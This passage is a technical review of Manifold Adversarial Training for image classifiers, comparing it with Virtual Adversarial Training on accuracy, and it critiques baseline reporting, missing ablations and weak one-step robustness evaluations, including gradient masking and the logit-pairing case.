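Their measurements show how loose such a bound can be. They took networks that others had adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, froze the layers that compute the features, and trained a new linear layer for each of three other datasets. The features could move roughly 12 to 55 times as far as was needed for the bound to cover the actual rise in the loss. Part of this gap comes from the inequalities themselves and from using a different attack for each side, but the gap is also consistent with much of the features' movement having little effect on the label.

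The stability of a prediction depends on the weights of the last layer, W, as well as on the smoothness of the features. With features from CIFAR-100 and labels from CIFAR-10, a penalty on W reduced its measured size from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46, even though the features were the same.

The label change L does not bound the feature change M. MAT's 128 CIFAR-10 features can move in at least 119 independent directions without changing any of the ten probabilities, so M can be arbitrarily large while L is zero. MAT's MNIST network generally has no such direction because it has only two features. L can still be much smaller than M there, but only because the score differences are small or the network is confident.

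### The label penalty fades where the network is confident

M doesn't depend on p. L does, and it fades as one label takes nearly all the probability. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, show that

$$\lambda_p\le p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big)$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities. With two labels at 0.5 each, this gives ½. If one of ten labels has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, it gives 0.011. The same change in the label scores can then produce an L at most about a forty-fifth as large as in the first case.

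In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, a paper unrelated to MAT, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose the largest eigenvalue of F as a measure of robustness and interpret high confidence as a sign of a stable region. Their bound on that eigenvalue uses the largest value of $p_k(1-p_k)$, which is too small by a factor of two. When two labels each have probability 0.5, $\lambda_p$ is ½ but p(1−p) is ¼. They are correct that F shrinks as confidence increases.

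Inferring stability from confidence is less safe, because F describes only an infinitesimal step. Suppose a two-label network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, but a perturbation within the radius lowers the score difference by 5. The probability falls to 0.40 and the predicted label changes. The quadratic formula gives L ≈ 0.12, while the true value is 0.86. VAT computes the true value once it has chosen r, so it would penalise this change if its search finds that direction.

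A network can also lower L by becoming more confident, without becoming less sensitive to the image. If it doubles all its label scores, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.9999. The slope of the scores doubles as well, but the second-order value of L still falls by a factor of about 24. M doesn't change if the features stay the same and only W grows.

This makes M useful at images that the network already classifies confidently, which late in training include most of the labelled ones. M still discourages movement at these images when L is close to zero.

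But fading also helps VAT push the decision boundary away from unlabelled images. M contains neither p nor W, so it does not depend on where the boundary lies. If M helps with unlabelled images, it must do so through the features.

Terjék replaced the KL divergence in VAT with the mean squared change in the label scores. This drops the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ, so the penalty no longer fades where the network is confident, but it still applies only to the label output. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, test accuracy rose from 82.46% to 83.54%. He calls the gain not very significant, and it is hard to interpret because he also replaced VAT's fixed radius of 8 with random radii from 1 to 10. Still, a network may benefit from smoothing its scores where it is confident, which requires no penalty on hidden features.

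### Shrinking the features

With identity covariance, M is a plain squared distance, so training can reduce it by shrinking the features and enlarging W, without making the network smoother. In the two-dimensional example, halving the features and doubling W cuts M from 0.045 to about 0.011 along x₁ and from 0.005 to about 0.001 along x₂. The bound on L stays the same because its constant becomes four times as large.

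Shrinking the features and enlarging W affects only M. It does not reduce L, the penalty of Miyato and colleagues, because L depends only on the output distribution. Doubling the label scores, as in the previous example, does reduce L, but it also changes the probabilities and therefore the classification loss.

A covariance that tracks the features should remove this advantage, but MAT's algorithm as printed doesn't quite do so. It holds the stored covariances fixed while it updates the network, so the gradient of M still pushes the features to shrink. The algorithm then updates the covariances, which returns M to roughly its old value, but the next step pushes the features to shrink again. Letting gradients flow through the covariance would stop this, though MAT's batches are probably too small to estimate the covariance well enough.

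The printed covariance update also leaves another loophole, because it measures spread around the origin rather than the mean. If the network adds a large constant to a feature and the last layer subtracts its effect, the stored variance grows but the predictions stay the same. For a feature with variance 1, raising the mean from 2 to 10 increases the stored variance from 5 to 101, so the same movement counts about a twentieth as much. The gradient doesn't directly push the network to do this, because the update treats the covariances as constants. Even so, a low M could partly reflect where the features are centred.

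Tracking the covariance has a less obvious effect as well. Suppose the features are an invertible linear function of the input, z = Ax, and the inputs in each class have covariance S. The features then have covariance ASAᵀ, and

$$M=\tfrac12\,r^\top A^\top(ASA^\top)^{-1}A\,r=\tfrac12\,r^\top S^{-1}r$$

For such a network, M doesn't depend on the weights, which is why diag(9, 1) gave 0.005 in every direction in the example. To reduce M, a network has to discard some directions of the input or respond nonlinearly, so that a small perturbation changes its features less than the differences between images of the class would suggest.

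Comparing the features with those of a fixed network can also prevent shrinking. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes public speech-recognition models to resist attacks built on the original model. It penalises the squared distance between the new model's features for the perturbed recording and the original model's features for the clean one. Shrinking the new features would increase this distance, so collapsed features do not minimise the penalty. But the penalty also keeps the new features close to the original ones, even if those are poor.

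### Whether feature smoothness is worth having

Zhang and colleagues justify M by claiming that the latent space is "much more informative" than the output, but the extra information may be irrelevant to the label. In the two-dimensional example, x₁ might be the brightness of the background. Smoothing its feature does not help the prediction, yet a search with M perturbs x₁ instead of x₂.

The matrix JᵀΣ⁻¹J measures how precisely one could recover a small change in the image from features blurred by noise with covariance Σ. Reducing M reduces this information. Penalising the features is therefore not justified just because they hold more information than the labels. The penalty has to remove harmful or useless information and keep the rest.

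How much the objection matters depends on the network. In the example, the drawback is temporary if the covariance is the identity. Training can lower the slope of the first feature from 3 to below 1 without affecting any prediction, and x₂ then becomes the worst direction for M too. In a deep network, the same hidden units usually respond to both relevant and irrelevant properties, so flattening one response may flatten the other. A penalty on irrelevant features could therefore waste capacity in such a network.

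A covariance that tracks the features partly addresses the objection, because it gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class already differ, probably including background brightness. But it gives a large weight to any feature that barely varies within a class, even if no label depends on that feature.

The case for feature smoothness is strongest when the features will be used for other tasks. Suppose someone later adds a second pair of labels to the example, with a score difference of 2z₁. A step of 0.1 along x₁ shifts that difference by 0.6 and gives L ≈ 0.045 at p = 0.5, nine times the worst value for the original labels. VAT on the original labels would not have protected against this, because their L is zero in this direction. A penalty on M with identity covariance would have smoothed the features along x₁.

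Nern and colleagues prove a bound that supports the same point in general, because its feature term doesn't depend on the new task. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for a theoretical model in which a few hidden components generate each input. Ordinary pre-training can produce features that leave a later classifier fragile. Adversarial pre-training can make a later classifier robust even if it trains only on clean data, provided that each hidden unit ends up responding to a single component. This result supports learning robust features, but not using M in particular to learn them.

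Feature smoothness is also more likely to help when the output needs most of the information in the features, as in speech recognition, where the model has to produce a long sequence of words. Nafez and colleagues tested their full method with and without the feature penalty on three models in three languages. In all nine combinations, the penalty lowered the word error rate on attacked recordings by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On clean recordings, the effect ranged from a 0.8-point improvement to a 0.6-point loss. These attacks came from the public model, and the penalty also kept the features close to that model's, so smoothness may not explain the whole gain.

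The argument is less clear with few labels. The last layer may still give weight to the wrong features, and L can only protect the features that the layer currently uses. M doesn't depend on W, but it can't move the boundary away from the unlabelled images, and its covariances come from the few labelled ones.

The objection is strongest for a single classification task with plenty of labels, where the features matter only for their effect on the predictions and L directly measures changes in the predictions. MAT's fully supervised tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are of this kind. M could still help there by smoothing the network where it is already confident, but the improvement probably wouldn't come from the extra information in the features.

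## Evidence on accuracy with full and partial labels

Zhang and colleagues report that MAT makes fewer errors than VAT on clean test images in all four of their comparisons, two with every training label and two with only a small labelled subset. The table gives the test errors as published.

| Dataset and labels | Network | No added penalty | VAT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all 60,000 | LeNet++ | 1.10% | 0.72% | 0.42% |
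| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 | Conv-Large | 6.76% | 5.81% | 4.40% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | Conv-Large | not given | 5.77% | 4.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Conv-Large | not given | 14.82% | 12.85% |

LeNet++ is the two-feature convolutional network from the center loss paper, and Conv-Large is the larger network from the VAT paper, with nine convolutional layers.

These differences are probably not due to chance. With full labels, MAT's test accuracy is 0.30 percentage points higher than VAT's on MNIST and 1.41 points higher on CIFAR-10, while the standard deviations between runs are only 0.02 to 0.03 points. But these standard deviations only measure how much a method's results vary when it is repeated in the same way. A fair comparison also requires VAT to have the same network, data preparation and amount of tuning as MAT.

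MAT's 4.40% error on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly low for a nine-layer network. Miyato and colleagues chose this unremarkable network so that they could credit any improvement to VAT, and for comparison they list a 1,001-layer ResNet with an error of 4.62%. MAT's result is possible, but it is a large effect for a regulariser, and a baseline trained with the same code would make it more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned three settings for MAT on a validation set, while Miyato and colleagues tuned only VAT's radius. For the tests with few labels, the MAT preprints don't report the chosen settings or the size of the validation set. If that set had 10,000 labelled images, as in the fully supervised tests, it would contain more labels than the training set.

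### Where the VAT figures come from

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues probably trained VAT themselves, since they also plot the features it learned in LeNet++. Their 0.72% error is worse than the 0.64% that Miyato and colleagues obtained with a fully connected network, which can't use the arrangement of the pixels. This is odd because convolutional networks such as LeNet++ usually do better on images. Having only two features may have hurt VAT, or the radius may have been poorly tuned. The results for adversarial training and random perturbations in the same table come from fully connected networks, so they are not a fair comparison with MAT.

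For CIFAR-10 with all labels, the MAT paper's figures for other methods appear to be copied from the VAT paper. The first version of the VAT paper, from April 2017, reported mean errors of 6.76% without a penalty and 6.25% with random perturbations. A later version changed these to 6.67% and 6.30% and left VAT at 5.81%. The 2019 version of the MAT paper has the older means, but its standard deviations of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02 match those in the later VAT paper exactly. New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce all of these numbers.

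Zhang and colleagues also trained VAT on CIFAR-10, using the best settings from the VAT paper, and plotted its learning curve beside MAT's. They don't report the final error, which would have been a better comparison than the published 5.81%.

The 14.82% that Zhang and colleagues give for CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels is the Conv-Large result from the first version of the VAT paper. Lecouat, Foo and colleagues (2018) also list it as the large network's result in *Semi-Supervised Learning with GANs*. It can be mistaken for the smaller network's result because the current VAT paper gives 14.87% for that network and 14.18% for Conv-Large.

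The 14.82% figure was out of date by the time MAT appeared, or very soon afterwards. *Manifold regularization with GANs for semi-supervised learning* (2018), which came out in the same month as the first MAT preprint, already gives the corrected figure of 14.18%. The 2019 MAT paper still gives 14.82% and adds a standard deviation of 0.13, whereas Miyato and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.38 for the corrected result. The correction reduces MAT's lead from 1.97 points to 1.33.

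Papers often copy published results, which can differ a lot from what the same method achieves with better tuning. Lecouat and colleagues reimplemented a semi-supervised method based on a generative adversarial network, which trains an image generator alongside the classifier. With smaller batches, more epochs and a different initialisation, the error fell from the published 18.63% to 15.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.11% to 5.6% on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues list the original figures. Tuning alone improved the method by more than MAT's lead over VAT on either dataset.

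### Entropy minimisation and data augmentation

The MAT preprints leave out VAT's best results. With the optional entropy minimisation term, VAT had an error of 4.28% on SVHN and 13.15% on CIFAR-10. This version of VAT beats MAT on SVHN by 0.62 points, or about 160 test images. On CIFAR-10, MAT is ahead by 0.30 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.21 across its runs.

A reader deciding which method to use would want to see results for VAT both with and without entropy minimisation. Entropy minimisation could also be added to MAT, which is a reason to leave out the VAT results that use it. But MAT already has an extra term, the information regulariser, so comparing it only with plain VAT is not obviously fairer. MAT's logarithm may also push predictions towards confidence, much as the entropy term does.

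Including them would also have undermined the claim that MAT has the best performance on SVHN. The table that Lecouat and colleagues published two months before the first MAT preprint lists four methods with errors below MAT's 4.90%. One is VAT with entropy minimisation, and the other three use generative adversarial networks. MAT would have had the lowest error on CIFAR-10.

Data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, could change the comparison even more. For VAT, Miyato and colleagues shifted the images by up to two pixels and flipped the CIFAR-10 images horizontally. The table compares MAT with their results for Conv-Large.

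| Method | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT, no augmentation | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation, no augmentation | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| VAT, augmentation | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation, augmentation | 3.86% | 10.55% |
| MAT, augmentation not stated | 4.90% | 12.85% |

The MAT preprints don't specify whether the training images were augmented. They do state that the semi-supervised tests follow the VAT paper's setting, and an appendix to that paper describes augmentation by shifts and flips. If MAT's training included these, its CIFAR-10 result should be compared with plain VAT's 11.36%, and MAT is worse by about 1.5 points. If it didn't, MAT is better by 1.33 points.

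Other parts of the setup differ or are unclear. Miyato and colleagues compute VAT's penalty on 128 images per update, while MAT uses 64 on CIFAR-10. Miyato and colleagues trained for 200,000 updates on CIFAR-10 because the networks had not converged after 48,000. The MAT preprints do not give the number of updates.

### Which part of MAT helps

Even if MAT beats VAT, the latent penalty M may not be the reason. MAT also adds the information regulariser, takes the logarithm of the smoothness penalty and probably searches for the perturbation with M instead of L. The preprints contain no ablation experiments, which would remove one component at a time.

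The experiments did not include VAT with center loss, but on MNIST center loss alone reduced the error from 1.10% to 0.86%, and VAT alone reduced it to 0.72%. If the two improvements added up, the combination would have an error of about 0.48%. If each method instead removed the same fraction of errors as it does alone, the error would be about 0.56%. MAT's error is 0.42%, so the compact classes that center loss encourages could alone account for between half and four-fifths of MAT's lead over VAT.

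This is a rough estimate, because the improvements may not combine in either way and MAT's regulariser differs from center loss. Still, it shows why the missing comparison with VAT plus center loss matters. A very low MNIST error also doesn't require adversarial smoothing, since the margin-based method of Wan and colleagues reached 0.39% without it, though with 100 features instead of two.

An informative ablation would train at least these versions:

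| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Softmax loss with the information regulariser | The effect of compact classes alone |
| VAT with the information regulariser | Whether MAT needs M at all |
| MAT without the information regulariser | Whether M helps when nothing pulls the classes together |
| MAT with M but not L | Whether smooth features can replace smooth outputs |
| MAT with L + M instead of log(L + M) | The effect of the logarithm |
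| MAT with a search that maximises L + M | The effect of choosing the perturbation with M alone |

VAT with the information regulariser is the most important of these. If it matched MAT, there would be little reason to calculate a KL divergence between Gaussian mixtures. If MAT did clearly better, the sixth version would help show whether the advantage comes from penalising M or from using M to choose the perturbation. Another version could replace M with a plain squared distance between features, to test whether the covariances matter.

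All versions should use the same network, augmentation, number of updates, labelled images and amount of tuning. With few labels, the standard deviation between runs is around 0.3 points, so eight runs of each version would give the difference between two versions a standard error of 0.15 points. That is enough to detect a gap of about 0.3 points, which is roughly MAT's lead on CIFAR-10 over VAT with entropy minimisation.

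Testing each component separately wouldn't be enough, because components can work much better together. *MixMatch* (2019), for example, combines guessed labels for unlabelled images with mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, mixup alone gave an error of 47.43%. According to *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), MixMatch without mixup gave 39.11% and the full method 11.80%. The effects of M and the information regulariser could also depend on each other, since M takes its covariances from the same features that the regulariser makes compact.

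The journal version may go further than the preprints. Its abstract mentions a fourth benchmark dataset and a series of visualisations, but no ablation.

### Feature plots and the smoothness curve

Zhang and colleagues plot the two LeNet++ features of the MNIST test images after training with the softmax loss, center loss, VAT and MAT. MAT's classes form the most compact and distinct groups, while VAT's features look much like those from the softmax loss. They suggest this may explain MAT's better accuracy.

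The information regulariser directly rewards compact classes, so the plots would probably show them even if M did nothing. The plots also include a counterexample to the proposed explanation, since VAT made about a third fewer errors than the softmax loss without visibly changing how the features are arranged. According to a footnote, the graph was smoothed by fitting a Gaussian over each point, which makes the spread of the classes harder to judge.

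The second piece of evidence is a curve of smoothness during training on CIFAR-10. For each network, Zhang and colleagues average the two penalties over the images:

$$R=\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[L(x_i,r_i)+M(x_i,r_i)\big]$$

Each perturbation has length 1. Zhang and colleagues report that MAT clearly increases smoothness compared with VAT and the ordinary network. A smoother network has a lower R by this formula, so they presumably mean that MAT reduces R.

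This is weak evidence because R is half the average of the quantity whose logarithm MAT minimises. VAT minimises only L, and the ordinary network minimises neither, so MAT would be expected to have the lowest R. The curve is a reasonable check that the optimisation works, but it can't establish that smoother features improve accuracy.

Adding L and M also hides which one changed. M can be far larger than L, so R could fall a lot while L stayed the same or rose. Separate curves would show whether MAT makes the output at least as smooth as VAT does, which isn't guaranteed if MAT searches with M alone. It is also unclear how to compute M for the other two networks, since they have no Gaussian mixture of their own. If the covariances came from each network's features, widely scattered classes would make M smaller without making the network smoother.

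A better test would use a measure that none of the methods trains on. For example, one could measure how much each network's predictions change under small shifts and rotations, then check whether the networks whose predictions change least also make the fewest errors.

### VAT in controlled comparisons

The best evidence on VAT itself comes from Oliver and colleagues, who were not proposing a competing method. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), they reimplemented several methods with the same network and training procedure. They aimed to compare the methods fairly rather than to reach the lowest possible error.

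| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-Label | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Pseudo-Label trains on the network's own confident predictions as if they were true labels. The Π-Model penalises differences between two predictions for the same image under random changes, and Mean Teacher compares the network's predictions with those of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's past weights. None of these methods searches for a worst-case perturbation.

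On CIFAR-10, VAT beat the competing methods, including Mean Teacher, by at least two points, with standard deviations between 0.27 and 0.63 points. On SVHN it only tied with Mean Teacher. These results are good evidence that smoothing the output in an adversarial direction helps when labels are few. Adding entropy minimisation improved VAT's accuracy by 0.73 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.28 points on SVHN, compared with 1.49 points on SVHN in the VAT paper's results without augmentation. The large advantage of VAT with entropy minimisation over MAT on SVHN may therefore depend on the VAT paper's setup.

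The comparison doesn't include MAT, and MAT's 12.85% error on CIFAR-10 can't be compared directly with the results in the table because VAT's error varies so much between implementations. With 4,000 labels, VAT's error is 13.86% in this comparison, 13.68% in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* and 11.05% in *MixMatch*. With 250 labels, the last two papers report 51.12% and 36.03%. This 15-point gap for nominally the same method makes MAT's lead of one or two points hard to interpret without a shared implementation.

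### Later semi-supervised methods

By 2019, VAT had clearly lost its lead on these benchmarks. The table compares the errors of VAT and MixMatch, both as reported in *MixMatch*.

| Dataset | Labels | VAT | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 36.03% | 11.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 11.05% | 6.24% |
| SVHN | 250 | 8.41% | 3.78% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 5.98% | 3.27% |

MixMatch uses no adversarial search and no penalty on hidden features, yet on CIFAR-10 it did about as well with 250 labels as VAT did with 4,000. Its lead over VAT is much larger than MAT's, so even if MAT's improvement is entirely real, other ways of using unlabelled images improved accuracy more.

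*Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* extends the adversarial search from small added perturbations to damaging transformations of the image. This reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from VAT's 13.68% to 11.26% with 4,000 labels, and from 51.12% to 36.31% with 250 labels. With 4,000 labels, the extended method was close to MixMatch without mixup (10.97%) but far behind full MixMatch (6.00%).

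These comparisons are from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show which methods lead today or whether any of those methods use an adversarial or feature-space penalty. They suggest that changing which perturbations a network has to resist can help at least as much as adding a second penalty for the same perturbation. The new transformations reduced VAT's error by 2.4 points with 4,000 labels, compared with at most 1.33 points for MAT after correcting VAT's figure.

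## Evidence on robustness to attack

MAT was the most robust method in five of Zhang and colleagues' six attack tests. But the attacks were weak, so the results don't show whether MAT would withstand a strong one.

### MAT under two one-step attacks

Zhang and colleagues perturbed every test image in MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and one that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They raised the noise level from 0 to 8 on MNIST and SVHN, and from 0 to 13 on CIFAR-10. They report the results only as curves, so readers have to estimate the size of MAT's lead by eye.

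At low noise, all the adversarially trained networks performed about equally well, and much better than the ordinary network. At higher noise, MAT did best in every test except the fast gradient sign attack on SVHN, where it came second to a network trained against that same attack. Zhang and colleagues don't find this exception surprising, and it shows that the choice of attack can affect the ranking.

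The six tests provide less evidence than six independent tests would. For the Euclidean attack, Zhang and colleagues use a formula from an earlier paper, which is the Euclidean version of the fast gradient step. Both attacks therefore take a single step based on the same gradient, and both are likely to fail if that gradient is misleading.

### The size of the perturbations

The paper gives no unit for the noise level, and neither common pixel scale makes sense for both attacks.

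| Pixel scale | Sign attack at level 8 | Euclidean attack at level 8, on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | each pixel changes by 8 times its full range | each pixel changes by about 0.29 on average |
| 0 to 255 | each pixel changes by 8/255 of its range | each pixel changes by about 0.3 of one brightness level |

The sign attack would destroy the image at level 1 on the first scale, and the Euclidean attack would have almost no effect on the network on the second. The two attacks may have used different scales, or the noise level may be the Euclidean length in both. With pixels from 0 to 1, a sign attack of Euclidean length 8 on MNIST would change each pixel by 0.29, close to the limit of 0.3 in standard tests.

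The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because MAT probably used whitened images there. If the noise level is instead a Euclidean length in ordinary pixel values from 0 to 1, level 13 changes each value by about 0.23 on average, more than seven times the usual limit of 8/255. Without knowing the unit, nobody can compare MAT's curves with published results for other defences.

The training radii were 2 on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. If the attacks used the same units, they reached four times the training radius on MNIST but stayed within it on CIFAR-10. MAT's lead at high noise would then be evidence of robustness beyond the training radius only on MNIST.

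### Plots and pictures

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the hidden features of attacked MNIST images for MAT and VAT using t-SNE, which arranges vectors in a plane so that near neighbours stay close. As the Euclidean noise level rose from 0 to 6, the classes became less distinct, but they remained better separated with MAT than with VAT. As in the plots of clean images, the information regulariser could account for much of this separation. The plots also depend on the same one-step attack as the accuracy curves.

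Other pictures show the perturbations that different methods found for an ordinarily trained network. MAT's search tended to turn one digit into another, for example a 3 into an 8 or a 7 into a 9, but the CIFAR-10 pictures showed no such pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that MAT produces the most serious attacks. But if a 3 really has become an 8, a network that classifies it as an 8 is right, and training it to keep classifying it as a 3 is a mistake. These pictures also don't show whether a network trained with MAT resists attack.

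### Why one step is not enough

A one-step attack uses the gradient at the clean image to find a nearby image that the model misclassifies. Training can make this gradient useless to the attack without removing the misclassified images, a failure known as gradient masking.

The gradient can vanish, for example. Suppose a two-class network has a single score, which the logistic function turns into a probability, and the score for some image is 2. Multiplying all scores by 10 changes no decision, but it raises this score to 20 and the probability to about 0.999999998, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The computed gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, so the fast gradient sign method returns the image unchanged. The network appears perfectly robust at that image, although its decision boundary hasn't moved.

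The gradient can also point the wrong way. Let m(t) be the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds its closest rival after moving a distance t along some direction, and suppose the attacker may move up to 0.3 either way. If m(t) = 1 − 5t, the gradient points the attacker towards positive t, and the label changes at t = 0.2. Now add a small ripple:

$$m(t)=1-5t+0.2\sin(50t)$$

The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.2, and the label still changes at about t = 0.19. But the slope at t = 0 is now +5 rather than −5, so a one-step attack goes to t = −0.3, where the margin is 2.4, instead of t = +0.3, where the network makes a mistake.

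One-step training can encourage this kind of distortion because the network only has to do well at the points that the training attack reaches. Teymourian and colleagues describe how, during catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under one-step attacks can rise above clean accuracy while accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero. One-step attacks are clearly not a valid test of robustness when they make the network more accurate.

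They also propose a warning sign that takes little compute, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the loss before and after the attack's step. It is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear and falls when the loss surface becomes distorted. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, it began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy against one-step and multi-step attacks visibly diverged. The same check could also be applied to a network trained with MAT.

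### Multi-step attacks and AutoAttack

A multi-step attack, such as the method of Mądry and colleagues, recomputes the gradient after each small step. This helps when the gradient changes direction within the allowed region, but it isn't always enough. In the example with the ripple, an attack that starts at t = 0 and takes very small steps gets stuck at about t = −0.02. An attack that starts at a random point finds a mistake about a quarter of the time, so ten random starts find at least one about 95% of the time. Larger steps can also carry an attack over small ripples.

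The attack's step size, number of steps and number of restarts all affect the measured robustness. AutoAttack reduces the need to choose these settings by hand. It combines several strong attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might find mistakes that it missed. Some methods can prove a lower bound, but as Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out, those bounds are usually too small to be useful unless the network was trained to raise them.

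If a network really is robust, stronger attacks tend to lower its measured accuracy only gradually. Liu and Ojha tested a ResNet-18 after standard multi-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel. Its accuracy was 53.39% under a 10-step attack, 52.27% under a 50-step attack and 48.93% under AutoAttack.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the squared difference between the logits (label scores) of a clean image and those of its perturbed copy. Their full loss is

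$$J+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|s(x_i)-s(x_i+r_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where s(x) is the vector of logits and J is the classification loss on both clean and perturbed images. They argued that ordinary adversarial training tells the network that both images have the same label, but not that they are more similar to each other than to other images of that class. Pairing the logits supplies this information and should, they hoped, lead to better internal representations. Zhang and colleagues' case for MAT is similar.

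Kannan and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255. Their attacks took at most 10 steps and were targeted, meaning they were designed to make the network choose one particular wrong label. Adversarial training without pairing had 3.9% accuracy under the worst of these attacks, and pairing raised this to 27.9%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy under targeted attack fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots of the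 loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% may exaggerate the effect of the stronger attack, because the two figures come from different models. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the original figure came from unreleased models. The released model was also trained with a classification loss on clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend using a mixture of clean and perturbed images.

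### A fairer test of logit pairing

Mosbach and colleagues trained the same networks with and without pairing, which makes their comparison more informative. They also tested logit squeezing, a less compute-intensive method from the same paper by Kannan and colleagues. It penalises large logits and adds random noise to the images, but uses no adversarial perturbations.

The table gives their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one. "Mixed" training uses half clean and half perturbed images.

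| Training method | 10 steps | 400 larger steps | 400 larger steps, best of 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean images with logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Mixed | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Mixed with logit pairing | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Perturbed images only | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Perturbed images with logit pairing | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

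Logit squeezing ranked best under the 10-step attack but nearly worst under the strongest one. The claim that MAT is robust also depends on how it ranks against other methods, and that ranking comes from attacks with fewer than 10 steps.

The results were similar on MNIST, where attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The default 40-step attack left logit squeezing with 70.6% accuracy. More and larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 random starts reduced it to 5.0%. A single run of an attack that estimates the slope without using gradients left 54.1%, so avoiding gradients doesn't guarantee a strong test.

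Adversarial logit pairing was much more robust than squeezing. On CIFAR-10 it raised the accuracy of mixed training by about three points under the strongest attack. This is probably more than chance, although Mosbach and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, which gives each figure a standard error of about one point. But pairing did not improve training that used only perturbed images. Mosbach and colleagues also warn that the remaining gains could come from a distorted loss surface.

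Logit pairing seems able to provide some robustness, but far less than Kannan and colleagues claimed. The ImageNet result alone would suggest that it provides none.

### Feature scattering

Feature scattering resembles MAT more closely because it uses hidden features to choose the perturbations. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) generate training images by perturbing a group of images together, taking into account how their features relate to one another. They choose the perturbations without using labels.

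Label leaking occurs when a perturbation built from the true label contains information about that label. A network can learn to use this information to classify the perturbed image correctly without becoming more robust. MAT and VAT avoid this because neither uses the true label to search for a perturbation.

But a search in feature space can miss the directions that change the label, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The network can then become stable against the perturbations that most disturb its features and still misclassify inputs perturbed in other directions.

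Zhang and Wang report that their method compared well with the best defences of the time. But when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they measured a much lower robust accuracy for the method than Zhang and Wang had claimed. That doesn't prove that the feature-based search caused the gap, because defences that use labels have failed in the same way.

### What this means for MAT

These two cases show that a plausible argument about better representations, even with good results under weak attacks, is poor evidence of robustness. They don't refute MAT, which differs from both methods. Logit pairing compares scores instead of features, while feature scattering compares groups of images and has no Gaussian mixture.

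Three features of MAT itself could also mask gradients. Its search uses one power iteration and then a single step of fixed length, so training never includes smaller perturbations. The logarithm in its objective may push the network towards very confident predictions, which can make the gradient vanish. The information regulariser, like logit squeezing, acts only on clean images, so it could change the loss surface without making the network resist perturbations.

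MAT's random starting direction is one reason for optimism. It varies the perturbations from one update to the next, and Wong and Rice found that random starts helped one-step training. MAT also doesn't train on the attacks that Zhang and colleagues used to test it, so its good results are less suspect than those of a network trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method. MAT is probably more robust than an ordinary network to small perturbations, but its lead over VAT could easily disappear under a stronger attack.

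The MAT preprints contain no multi-step attack, and the abstract of the 2021 journal version mentions no attack of any kind.

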